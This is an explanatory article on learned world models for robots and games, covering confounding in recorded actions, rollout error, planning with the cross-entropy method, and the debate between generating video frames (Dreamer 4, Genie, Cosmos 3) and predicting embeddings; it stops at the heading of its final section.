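# Generative World Models, Their Hallucinated Predictions, and Prediction in Latent Space

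## World models and how they forecast the effects of actions

A world model is a machine-learning system that predicts how an environment will change, given what has happened so far and the next action. Engineers build world models for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing agents because trying an action for real can be slow, costly or dangerous. With a good enough model, a robot can compare the predicted results of hundreds of possible movements and carry out only one.

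*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) notes that researchers also use the term loosely, applying it both to explicit models of an environment's dynamics and to any predictive regularities inside a large network. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuing debate over whether the purpose of a world model is to understand the world or to forecast it. The narrower sense is the one that matters for planning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives three properties that separate such a model from an ordinary predictor: its forecasts depend on the action, it can run forward for many steps, and its forecasts feed into decisions. A program that only continues a video clip lacks the first property.

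Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup across a table to a marked spot while one fixed camera films the scene. The observation, $o_t$, is the camera image at time $t$. The state, $s_t$, is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the positions of the cup and gripper, the weight of the cup, and how slippery the table is. Much of this isn't visible in the image. The action, $a_t$, is the command to the arm, such as a hard push two centimetres to the left. The history, $h_t$, consists of all images up to time $t$ and all earlier actions. It helps narrow down the hidden part of the state. For example, a cup that barely moved under the last push is probably heavy.

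Most designs have an encoder, which turns the history into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent $z_t$. A predictor takes the latent and an action and outputs a forecast of the next latent. A decoder, if the design includes one, turns a latent back into a picture:

$$z_t = E(h_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = D(\hat{z}_{t+1})$$

The hat marks a forecast. Many predictors output a probability distribution instead of a single latent, since the same push can end in more than one way. The quantity that all this machinery should approximate is

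$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, do(a_t))$$

or in words, the probability of each possible next picture, given the history, if the robot performs action $a_t$. The "do" is the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It marks an intervention, an action that someone sets from outside, as opposed to one that merely turns up in the records. This may look pedantic, but it can change a forecast by a factor of five.

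### Recorded actions and chosen actions

Suppose that a human operator produced the training data by steering the arm to push 100 opaque cups, half of them full of water and half empty. The full and empty cups looked the same on camera, but the operator had filled them and knew which was which. A hard push slides a full cup and always tips an empty one, so the operator pushed hard on 45 of the 50 full cups. Through carelessness, the operator also pushed hard on 5 of the 50 empty ones.

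In the records, then, 5 of 50 hard pushes end with a tipped cup, and a model that fits the records perfectly will forecast a 10 per cent chance of tipping. Now the robot picks a hard push for the next cup without knowing what is in it. The true chance of tipping is 50 per cent. With $x$ for the hidden fact, full or empty, the two calculations are:

$$p(\text{tip} \mid \text{hard}) = \sum_x p(\text{tip} \mid x, \text{hard})\, p(x \mid \text{hard}) = 0 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$$

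$$p(\text{tip} \mid do(\text{hard})) = \sum_x p(\text{tip} \mid x, \text{hard})\, p(x) = 0 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

The physics is the same in both lines and only the weights differ. Adding a million more pushes by the same operator would still give 10 per cent. Testing on new recordings from that operator would not expose the fault either, because 10 per cent is the right answer for those recordings. *Do-JEPA* (2026), a paper on latent world models, similarly argues that a model can fit its logs by attributing outcomes to the wrong variable, and that the prediction error will not show this.

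Designers can also create the problem themselves. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy case. An agent walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0, so always hugging gives 0.25 on average. But the agent's past experience comes from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that looked first and mostly hugged teddies. A model trained on that experience to predict reward from the actions alone, without knowing which bear appeared, will predict a reward close to 1 for visiting the forest and hugging. If the agent could instead stay at home for a reward of 0.6, planning with this model would lead it to choose the forest, where even the best policy averages only 0.5.

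Rezende and colleagues conclude that any information the policy used but the model lacks acts as a confounder, a hidden common cause of action and outcome. Medical records are a familiar example, since doctors choose treatments for reasons that the record may omit. The paper focuses on models that skip the intermediate observations, but it seems to follow that an encoder could cause a similar problem by discarding information the demonstrator used. This argument doesn't establish how often that happens in practice.

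*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studies when ordinary recordings suffice for a robot arm that manipulates blocks. It proves that $p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ equals $p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, do(a_t))$ under four conditions. The recorded outcome must be the outcome of the recorded action. Every action of interest must have had some chance of occurring in that situation. Setting the action must replace the operator's choice without changing the physics. Finally, nothing outside the history may have influenced both the action and the outcome. The proof is essentially the pair of lines above. If the operator chose based only on the history, the action carries no further information about the hidden physics, so $p(x \mid h, a) = p(x \mid h)$ and the weights in those lines are equal.

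A hidden weight therefore does no harm by itself. If the operator had not known which cups were full, the records would have given 50 per cent, and the model's uncertainty would have been justified. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) and *Shaking the foundations* (2021) both conclude that conditioning on recorded actions is safe when there is no hidden common cause. The simplest way to guarantee this is to let the robot choose some of its training actions at random.

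The second condition is about coverage, meaning how densely the data sample the combinations of states and actions that the model will face. It can fail with no hidden cause at all. In Push-T, a standard test in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, expert demonstrators who are far from the block nearly always move towards it. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, point out that a model can then reach a low error by ignoring its action input and forecasting the demonstrator's habit:

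$$q(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the true chance that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the demonstrator picks that action in that state. Because the sum runs over all actions, the forecast $q$ doesn't depend on the action the planner supplies. When Nam and colleagues varied the action input, the model's forecasts changed less in exactly these regions, and the model did poorly on Avoid-T, a task that only requires steering around the block. Such gaps are one suspected source of hallucination, a fluent prediction that the true environment would almost never produce after that history and action.

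### Rollouts and planning

World models are usually trained to predict a single step. In the simplest version, described by Ding and colleagues, training adjusts the model $M_\theta$ to minimise the average squared error $\lVert s' - M_\theta(s,a) \rVert^2$ over recorded transitions from $s$ to $s'$. Moving the cup to its mark takes many pushes, however, so the planner needs a rollout. The encoder processes the current picture, which is the only camera input, and the predictor combines the resulting latent with the first action. The output goes back into the predictor with the second action, and this repeats until the end of the plan.

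From the second step on, the predictor works on its own output, which is slightly wrong and perhaps slightly unlike anything in the training data. Errors can then compound. If every step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the dynamics stretch any existing error by a factor of at most $L$, the error after $H$ steps can reach

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

With an error of one millimetre per step, the worst-case error after 20 steps is 20 millimetres if $L$ is 1 and about 187 millimetres if $L$ is 1.2. Real errors partly cancel, but pushing does amplify some errors. For example, a gripper that meets the cup a little off centre spins it instead of sliding it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI* that accuracy over one step does not guarantee accuracy over many.

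Model-predictive control (MPC) limits the damage. The planner searches for a good sequence of actions in the model, the robot executes only the start of it, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner begins again from there. Gao and colleagues write a typical objective as

$$\max_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j\, \hat{r}(z_{t+j}, a_{t+j}) + \gamma^H \hat{V}(z_{t+H})\right]$$

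where $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward at each step, $\hat{V}$ estimates what the situation at the end of the plan is worth, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Given a picture of the cup on its mark, the planner can instead minimise the distance between the final latent of the rollout and the latent of that goal picture.

Checking every plan is out of the question. If a push has two numbers, direction and force, a plan of ten pushes has twenty. Many planners therefore use the cross-entropy method, which for the cup might run as follows (the sizes are illustrative):

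1. Start with a wide bell curve for each of the twenty numbers.
2. Draw 300 plans at random from these curves.
3. Roll out each plan in the model from the current latent, and score where the cup ends up.
4. Keep the 30 best plans.
5. Refit the curves, so that their centres and widths match those 30 plans.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about five times, while the curves narrow around the promising plans.
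7. Execute the first push of the plan at the centre of the curves, take a new picture, and return to step 1.

Planning a single push with five rounds of 300 ten-step plans takes 15,000 calls to the predictor, so the compute needed for each prediction matters a great deal. PlaNet, an early planner that works on latents, uses this method to maximise predicted reward, and the later DINO-WM uses it to minimise distance to a goal picture. Planners differ in how many steps of a plan they execute before the next observation. Nam and colleagues execute all 25, which relies more on the rollout than the method above does.

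A plan can score well in the search because it is good or because the model errs in its favour, and the search can select either kind. Gao and colleagues note that longer plans and more candidates increase the exposure to such errors. A model that is accurate on average over the recordings may therefore still lead to poor plans, because the search favours plans whose results the model overestimates.

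### What a model can learn to predict

The next picture shows where the cup ends up, but it also shows wood grain, shadows, a reflection on the glaze and perhaps a curtain moving in the background. Designers have to decide how much of this the model should predict, and they choose the training target accordingly.

The most literal prediction target is pixels. DriftWorld, one of the models that Nam and colleagues compare, outputs future frames directly from past frames, actions and random noise.

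A second option is to predict a code, a latent from which a decoder can rebuild the original picture. Engineers first train an encoder and a decoder together to compress and restore frames (such a pair is often called a tokenizer), and then train a predictor to forecast the codes. IRASim, another model in the same comparison, works on codes from the ready-made tokenizer of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. The code has to preserve the grain of the table, at least roughly, because the decoder needs it. Models that predict pixels or codes of this kind are generative world models.

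An embedding is a latent that does not have to support reconstruction of the input. The encoder embeds the actual next picture, and the predictor is trained to bring its output close to that embedding. The encoder may drop details that do not help, such as wood grain. This training risks collapse, in which the encoder maps every picture to nearly the same embedding and prediction becomes trivially easy but useless. DINO-WM avoids collapse by using a frozen encoder, DINOv2, that was already trained on images. LeWorldModel trains the encoder and predictor together and adds a term to the training loss to counter collapse. Both belong to the main family of embedding predictors, the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022.

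The simplest prediction target is reward alone, or reward and a few other quantities that a planner needs. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, predicts rewards, the value of positions and promising moves, without ever reconstructing an observation. Zidan and colleagues cite its superhuman play in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games as proof that predicting these quantities can be enough. In the cup example, such a model would predict how close the cup will come to the mark, but not what the cup will look like.

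A world model is generative in the sense relevant here if its training penalised leaving visible detail, such as wood grain, out of the latent, wherever its computation takes place. The usual labels are misleading because most models called "pixel-level", including IRASim, do nearly all their arithmetic on codes and produce pixels only at the end, so "latent" describes them as well as it describes a JEPA. Having a decoder does not make a model generative. DINO-WM has one, but its designers trained it separately to view the predictions, and the planner never uses it. Some models mix the training targets, so the distinction is not always clear.

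### Early history

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. Craik divided this process into three steps: translating outside events into symbols, inferring other symbols from them, and translating the results back into events. These steps correspond fairly well to an encoder, predictor and decoder, although Craik's last step could also be just recognising that a prediction had come true. Craik used Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide, to illustrate that "the model need not resemble the real object pictorially". That point is still a good one, though it would be a stretch to enlist Craik in an argument about neural networks.

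Neural versions appeared around 1990. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber paired two recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries over from one time step to the next. The model network predicted the next input from the last input and the controller's latest action, and the controller learned from error signals passed back through the model. Schmidhuber wanted the model to predict all the inputs, not only the "pain" and "pleasure" signals that served as reward, because actions lead to reward through their effects on the environment. The paper also described a form of the coverage problem, a deadlock in which the controller repeats one action indefinitely and the model never gets data on the alternatives. In the same year, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, improved plans by passing error signals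 through a chain of learned models, and tested the method on a robotics task and on balancing a pole.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularized the term "world model" with a design in three parts. A vision part compresses each frame of a video game into a code (32 numbers in the car-racing experiment). A memory part, which is a recurrent network, takes the current code and action and outputs a probability distribution for the next code. A very small controller chooses the actions. The training data came from 10,000 episodes of random play, which rules out confounding by design. In the racing game, where 900 points counts as solving the task, the controller averaged 906 with access to the memory part and 632 without it.

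Ha and Schmidhuber's second experiment showed a weakness of planning in a learned model. They trained a controller entirely inside a model of a shooting game, in which the player must dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps, and then moved it to the real game. At the model's lowest randomness setting, the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 of random play. The monsters in that version of the model never fired, so the controller had nothing to dodge. With more randomness, the controller averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. It coped even though the codes did not preserve the number of monsters in the room, a detail the vision part lost despite being trained only to rebuild the picture.

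Reconstruction had missed a detail that looks important, but the detail turned out not to matter much, so each side in the dispute can find some support in that result. Advocates of generative world models argue that a model that must account for everything visible is the least likely to omit something a later decision depends on. Advocates of embedding prediction reply that much of what is visible is unpredictable or irrelevant, and that training a model to generate it wastes computation and encourages convincing footage of impossible events.

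## The view that a world model should generate what will be seen

In early 2026 most world models in robotics were video models, as Majumdar observes in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (2026). Majumdar is a roboticist who had worked on testing robot policies inside Veo, Google's video generator. The essay describes two ways to plan with such models. A robot can generate a video in which the task succeeds, then use another model to infer the movements that would produce it. Alternatively, a planner can use a model that takes actions as input to search over possible actions, as in the cup example.

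Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, takes actions as input. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on about 2,500 hours of people playing the block-building game Minecraft, with a record of every key press and mouse movement. Of its two billion adjustable weights, 400 million are in the tokenizer and the rest are in a dynamics model, which serves as the predictor.

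### Learning the code

A frame of 640 by 360 pixels contains 691,200 numbers, far too many to predict one by one at playing speed. Dreamer 4's tokenizer cuts the frame into patches. Its encoder is a transformer, a network in which each part of the input can draw on the others, and it gathers the contents of the patches into a set of latent tokens. A narrow layer squeezes each token into a shorter list of numbers between −1 and 1. These lists make up the code, and the decoder has to rebuild the whole frame from them. The training loss is

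$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPIPS}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}$ is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPIPS}}$ compares the two pictures through the features that a ready-made vision network finds in them, which tracks what people notice better than raw pixel differences do.

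During training, Hafner and colleagues hide a random share of the patches in each picture, from none to 90 per cent, and the tokenizer must still rebuild the whole picture. If the handle of a cup is hidden, its encoding has to be based on the rest of the cup. This should favour codes that describe whole objects, and the team found that hiding patches made the generated videos more spatially consistent.

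The team then freezes the tokenizer, so if the code omits a detail, the dynamics model cannot predict it, however long it trains. Ha and Schmidhuber's model of a shooting game already had this problem, because its code did not reliably preserve the number of monsters.

### Predicting the next frame by removing noise

A predictor that minimises squared error has trouble with events that have more than one possible outcome. Suppose one number in the code is +1 if the cup tips left and −1 if it tips right, and the two are equally likely. The guess with the lowest average squared error is 0, which matches neither outcome and probably decodes to a blurry image.

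Flow matching deals with this by arriving at the answer in stages. It is a form of diffusion, the method behind most image and video generators, in which a network learns to turn noise into data. For each training example, the computer mixes the true code with noise and asks the network which direction leads from the noise to the code:

$$z^{(\tau)} = (1-\tau)\,n + \tau z, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f_\theta(z^{(\tau)}, \tau, c) - (z - n) \big\rVert^2$$

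Here $z$ is the true code of the next frame, and $n$ is noise, a list of random numbers, as long as $z$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The signal level $\tau$ is a random number between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the clean code), and $z^{(\tau)}$ is the mixture of $z$ and $n$ at that level. The condition $c$ contains the codes of past frames and the actions, including the action whose effect the model should predict. The network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, is trained to output $z - n$, the direction from the noise to the code. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training frames, noise and signal levels.

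The network receives only the mixture, so it has to infer the probable code. For the tipping cup, the mixture at $\tau = 0$ contains no information about the code, and the best guess is still 0. Suppose the mixture is 0.3 at $\tau = 0.5$. A code of +1 would require noise of −0.4, while a code of −1 would require noise of 1.6, which is rarer, so the odds are about 3.3 to 1 that the cup tips left. If the mixture is 0.7 at $\tau = 0.8$, a code of −1 would require noise of 7.5, which practically never happens, so the network can predict +1.

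To generate a frame, the model starts from fresh noise and takes $K$ steps of size $d = 1/K$:

$$z^{(\tau+d)} = z^{(\tau)} + d\, f_\theta(z^{(\tau)}, \tau, c)$$

In each run, the cup tips one way or the other. Different starting noise may change the outcome, and over many runs a well-trained model should produce each outcome as often as it really occurs. The network therefore represents a probability distribution over next frames, although it outputs only one frame at a time.

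Dreamer 4 modifies this method for long rollouts. Every frame in a training clip gets its own signal level, and the network learns to remove noise from each frame while also using it as history for later ones. The network is therefore trained to predict from an imperfect past, as it must when it runs on its own output. During generation, the model also adds a little noise to the earlier frames, so that small flaws in them do less harm.

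The network also predicts the clean code $z$ rather than the direction $z - n$. The direction contains random noise, which makes it jagged, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that producing jagged outputs causes subtle errors that accumulate from frame to frame. They tested this with the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real ones (lower is better). The finished model scored 57, while a version that predicted directions scored 124. Another training technique lets the model take large steps accurately, so it needs only four per frame, while typical diffusion models need 64 or more.

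The model represents actions as separate tokens. It converts each key press and mouse movement into a list of numbers and places it in the sequence among the codes for the frames. The network can use only the present and the past, up to 192 frames back, or 9.6 seconds of play.

Hafner and colleagues then train an agent within the same network, and they guard against biases like those in the cup operator's records. They give the agent a label for its current task but hide it from the part of the network that predicts frames. Otherwise that part could learn that players with the task of mining a diamond tend to end up with one, and predict diamonds whatever the agent did. They also train frame prediction only on a uniform sample of the recordings, because the sample they selected for success would make the predictions too optimistic.

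The agent practises entirely inside the model. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. The diamond rate is low, but finding one takes over 20,000 actions, and no earlier agent had done it after learning from recordings alone.

### Video without action labels

Most video shows what happened but not which buttons or motor commands caused it. The first version of Genie, which Google DeepMind introduced in February 2024, learned to work around this. Its training data were 30,000 hours of footage from two-dimensional platform games, without any labels. During training, one network looks at the frames up to time $t$ and also at the next frame, and summarises what changed in a latent action $u_t$. A second network has to rebuild the next frame from the past frames and $u_t$ alone:

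$$u_t = A(o_{1:t},\, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = G(o_{1:t},\, u_t)$$

If $u_t$ could be any list of numbers, $A$ could encode the whole next frame in it, so Genie allows only eight values. Under this limit, $u_t$ is most useful when it encodes whatever explains most of the change between frames and can't be predicted from the past. In a platform game, this is usually the player's move. After training, $A$ is no longer needed. A user picks one of the eight values, and the model generates the next frame. The user learns by trial what each value does, such as making the character jump.

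The weakness is that $u_t$ comes from the outcome, so training does not separate changes the player caused from changes that merely happened. In footage from a moving car, the most informative thing for $u_t$ to encode might well be that the car ahead brakes, and a planner that picked this value would be choosing what another driver does. The problem is mostly absent in platform games with one moving character, but it seems harder to avoid on a busy street.

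Dreamer 4 instead relies on a small amount of footage labelled with the player's actions. Where a clip has no action labels, the network receives a fixed placeholder, and its forecast has to cover everything the player might have done. Labelled clips teach it to narrow that forecast. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all 2,541 hours of video, with action labels for only part of it. They then gave each version the real actions and measured how closely 16 generated frames matched the real ones. They set 0 per cent as the result of a model trained without actions and 100 per cent as the result of one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of labels, the model scored 53 per cent on a measure of pixel error and 75 per cent on a measure of local structure. With 100 hours, the scores were 85 and 100 per cent.

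They also withheld all action labels from two regions of the game, the Nether and the End, which look very different from the ordinary landscape. The model still reached 76 and 80 per cent there, but it needed footage of the regions. In an earlier experiment without footage of the Nether, the results there were poor.

This is good evidence that a model can learn how a place looks and behaves from unlabelled video and learn what the controls do from elsewhere. It only partly supports the hope of learning mostly from internet video, because the same key moves the player forward in every part of Minecraft, while a robot gripper doesn't move like the human hands and bodies that internet video mostly shows.

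### Fitting one video model to many robots

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 is a large-scale attempt to bridge that gap. NVIDIA released it at the end of May 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and retrain it. The technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes versions with 4, 16 and 64 billion weights, of which NVIDIA published the two larger ones first. The model uses the tokenizer from Wan2.2, an existing video generator, without further training. According to the model card, NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), the part that generates images and video trained on 767 million images, 348 million videos and only 8 million samples with actions.

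Cosmos 3 has to accept commands for cars, cameras, human hands and several kinds of robot. It expresses most of them as changes of pose, where a pose is a position together with an orientation. If $T_t$ is the pose of a gripper at time $t$, written as a matrix, then its movement is

$$\Delta T_t = T_{t-1}^{-1}\, T_t$$

A single arm needs ten numbers per step: three for the change of position, six for the rotation, and one for how far the gripper is open. A human seen from a head camera needs 57, because the numbers also have to cover the wrists and fingertips. Each type of body has its own small input layer, which converts its numbers into a token of standard size, and all types share the rest of the network. What the network learns from human hands about pushing can therefore, at least in principle, help with a gripper.

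The report treats the frames and actions of a clip as one sequence and varies which of them contain noise. When the actions are clean and the future frames are noisy, the network predicts the results of the actions, which makes it a world model. When the frames are clean and the actions are noisy, it infers which actions would produce those frames, so it can also perform the second step of the plan-by-video method that Majumdar describes. When both are noisy, it generates actions along with the frames that should follow from them.

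A model that takes changes of pose as input does not need the details of each robot's motors. However, the records contain the movement that the gripper made, which may differ from the movement that the controller requested. If a heavy cup stops the gripper after one centimetre, the data show a movement of one centimetre, and a model given that movement as input never has to learn that heavy cups stop grippers. A planner can only request movements, so using the model for planning would require assuming that the arm carries them out. This probably matters little while the arm moves through empty space and more when it touches something.

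Long rollouts can also lose information about hidden objects. In NVIDIA's published example, the model receives one frame and 16 actions and generates 16 frames. The last of these becomes the starting frame for the next 16 actions, and so on for four rounds, which gives 6.4 seconds of video. Only one frame passes from each round to the next, so if the gripper hides a small object in that frame, the next round has no visual record of it.

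In its model card for Cosmos 3, NVIDIA states that the model has no explicit physics simulator and only approximates contact, the persistence of objects and physical laws, so objects may disappear or change shape and collisions may look wrong. NVIDIA warns against treating the output as physically accurate simulation.

NVIDIA added four models for interactive simulation on 5 November 2026, introduced in Joshi's *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (2026). Each has 16 billion weights, according to *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (2026) by the developer Andrew O'Shei. One of them, Sim-Bimanual, predicts frames directly from the 59 joint values of a two-armed robot. Another, Sim-Transfer, also generates frames but doesn't have to forecast what happens, because a conventional simulator calculates the physics, including contacts and distances,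 and the model only turns the result into realistic pictures. O'Shei considers this division of labour far more reliable for testing robot policies.

### Genie 4 and the Waymo World Model

Google DeepMind's later Genie models produce worlds that a person can explore on a screen. For Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) showed several videos that began with the same frame and diverged because the player took different actions. Genie 3 followed in August 2025. According to the abstract of *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, it runs at 720p and 24 frames per second, and its worlds stay consistent for minutes. Users can also type in an event while the world is running.

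Hafner and colleagues were less impressed with Genie 3 as a place to train agents, writing that it and similar models still struggled with the precise physics of objects. They could not include it in their Minecraft comparison because it accepted only camera movements and a single all-purpose "interact" button.

The current version is Genie 4, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced in *Genie 4* on 27 October. It adds sound, more natural human movement and better physics, and Google's Gemini models help steer it. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, lists its limits. A session lasts around a minute. Visual details and object persistence can drift, more so in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves around. Interactions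 between several independent characters remain a research problem, and the model cannot reproduce real places exactly.

Google DeepMind is also trying Genie 4 on robot tasks. In its example, a Gemini model writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. This tests whether the plan makes sense more than whether the movements would work, because a caption such as "pick up the cup" already describes success. A planner choosing between two grips needs a model that can show one of them failing.

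Waymo, which runs robotaxis in American cities, has put this technology to its most practical use so far. The Waymo World Model, introduced in February 2026, adapts Genie 3 to generate lidar data (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images. Engineers can specify how the car drives, how the road is laid out and what other vehicles do, and describe the weather and time of day in words. They can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation.

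Waymo uses the model to simulate situations that its cars hardly ever meet, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Such situations are probably the best argument for starting from general video, since the internet has plenty of footage of elephants and no fleet of cars will ever record enough. Their rarity also makes the forecasts difficult to check. Testing whether a simulated elephant reacts realistically to an approaching robotaxi would require recordings of real elephants in that situation, and Waymo simulates it because it lacks those recordings.

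### The case for predicting frames

Majumdar used to find the arguments for embedding prediction convincing but changed position, at least for the near future, after working with Veo. One reason is that a video model has an unambiguous task, which is to predict the next frame of a recording. Majumdar compares this to language models, which acquired many abilities from the equally plain task of predicting the next word, and notes that video models have learned skills such as separating objects from their background. An embedding predictor is meant to predict whatever is predictable, which leaves its target unspecified and makes collapse possible.

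In practice, a video model's target is slightly more complicated than this. Dreamer 4's dynamics model predicts codes, so the size of an error depends on how the tokenizer arranges its code, which in turn depends on choices such as the factor of 0.2 in the loss. The need to reconstruct still prevents collapse without any extra precaution, because a decoder cannot rebuild different pictures from a constant code.

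A second advantage is that engineers can measure progress. Majumdar contrasts LPIPS and similar standard scores for generated pictures with the training loss of JEPAs, which may be a poor guide to how useful the model will be. Scores for video are also imperfect. Hafner and colleagues added a component to Dreamer 4 that visibly made objects more consistent over time but made no measurable difference to the Fréchet Video Distance. That distance also compares collections of clips without checking which action led to which clip, so a model that ignored its action input could in principle score well. A better test for a world model is to compare each forecast with the real video after the same actions, as Hafner and colleagues did in their experiments on action labels.

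People can also inspect the output. An engineer watching a rollout will notice a second cup appearing from nowhere, but wouldn't spot an error in an embedding by looking at its numbers. Majumdar suggests automating the check by generating several videos, having a vision-language model score them, and discarding the unrealistic ones. This works for visible errors, but not for wrong probabilities. In the cup example, the model that forecasts a 10 per cent chance of tipping and the one that forecasts 50 per cent both generate realistic cups, so a single video doesn't show which model is right.

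Many robot policies take camera images as input. A simulator that tests such a policy in a closed loop, where the policy responds to each new prediction, must therefore generate complete images, unless the policy is built around the embeddings of one particular world model. Images are also easy to edit. Majumdar and colleagues added new objects to a real photograph or changed its background, gave the result to Veo as the first frame, and observed how the policy performed.

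Majumdar's main argument, however, is that film-makers and social media companies will pay for better video models whether or not robots need them. Depth cameras came to robotics from video games, and motion sensors from smartphones. NVIDIA's *10M Downloads and Counting* reports ten million downloads of Cosmos models, so there is real demand. But the buyers may care about different things. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, imagines someone who turns a corner in a generated castle, comes back, and finds a tower that wasn't there before. A film-maker trying out a shot might not mind, but a game designer would, and the change would presumably cause problems for a robot too. Commercial pressure is therefore a stronger reason to expect more realistic video than to expect correct forecasts.

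Majumdar acknowledges that all video models for robotics have the same hallucinations, in which objects duplicate themselves, appear from nowhere, vanish, or change shape, sometimes after passing behind something else. Quality declines after 20 to 30 seconds at most. Majumdar expects video models to lead for two or three years, especially in the short manipulation tasks that still occupy much of robotics, but would bet on JEPAs becoming a critical component within about five years, once robots have to plan further ahead. Majumdar also expects the two to work together. The essay is therefore a case for generating frames now, not a claim that frames are the right target in the long run.

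### Does accurate video require understanding?

When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora in February 2024, it made the bolder claim that scaling up such models was a promising path towards general simulators of the physical world. Its report, *Video generation models as world simulators*, also admitted that Sora got basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering. Sora took text, images and video as input, but not a robot's actions, so it was not a world model in the narrower sense that matters for planning.

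The usual objection is that a model can generate a video that looks right without understanding what is happening in it. Popular AI asks whether Genie 4 maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts what the world should look like next.

Advocates of generative models would reply that predicting the picture accurately requires representing what produces it. To forecast whether a cup will slide or tip, a model has to estimate the cup's weight from how it moved before. To show the right number of towers after a walk around the corner, it has to retain information about them. On this view, the task is sound, and a hallucination shows that the model hasn't yet learned it well enough.

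Training for low average error can teach a model to predict small but important parts of a picture, provided the rest is easy to predict. A cup 60 pixels wide and 80 high takes up about 2 per cent of a 640 by 360 frame. If the table under it doesn't move, the model can learn to copy the table from the previous frame almost without error, and much of the remaining error then comes from the cup. The objection that small objects affect the average too little is stronger when the background also changes in ways that nobody can predict, like leaves in the wind, since these changes produce errors that no amount of learning removes.

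The more serious problem is that a model can predict recorded pushes accurately and still be wrong about pushes that the robot chooses, as in the example of the operator who knew which cups were full. Learning to predict footage teaches a model the causes that matter for predicting that footage. To test whether it has learned the effects of actions, someone has to take actions that the recorded players would not have taken.

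Hafner and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a human player tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside Dreamer 4 and earlier models of Minecraft. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, 5 in the large version of Oasis, a model from the companies Decart and Etched, and none in Lucid. Opening a door or placing a torch worked in Oasis, but when the player had placed a few blocks of a wall, the model filled in large structures that nobody had built.

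Hafner and colleagues attribute this to a lack of understanding of how the game works. The mistake also resembles what Nam and colleagues found in a model that forecast a demonstrator's habits. People who place a few blocks usually go on to build something, so a model could reduce its error by expecting the building. Dreamer 4 is also trained to predict frames but mostly avoids the mistake, which suggests that predicting frames doesn't make it inevitable. The comparison doesn't show which difference between the models was responsible, and sixteen tasks with a human judge is a small test. Dreamer 4's memory also covers only 9.6 seconds, and the items in the player's inventory sometimes change without reason. Other researchers' controlled tests of physical laws in video generators had less favorable results.

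Some evidence also comes from what the models are useful for. Hafner and colleagues trained two agents to imitate players, one starting from Dreamer 4's world model and the other from Gemma 3, a vision-language model trained with far more data and computation. The first agent did better, which they take as a sign that predicting video leads to an understanding that also helps with decisions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports a test on the earlier Dreamer 3 in which the team blocked different training signals from shaping the latent. The agent depended mostly on reconstructing its observations, and less on predicting rewards.

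These results favour predicting frames over predicting rewards or relying on general knowledge from text and images. They are weaker evidence for predicting frames over predicting embeddings. Familiarity with the game may explain part of the lead over Gemma 3, because Dreamer 4's world model had already trained on the Minecraft recordings from which the agent then learned, while Gemma 3 was trained on other data. An embedding predictor trained on the same recordings would have been a better comparison, but neither experiment included one.

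## The view that a world model should predict in an embedding space

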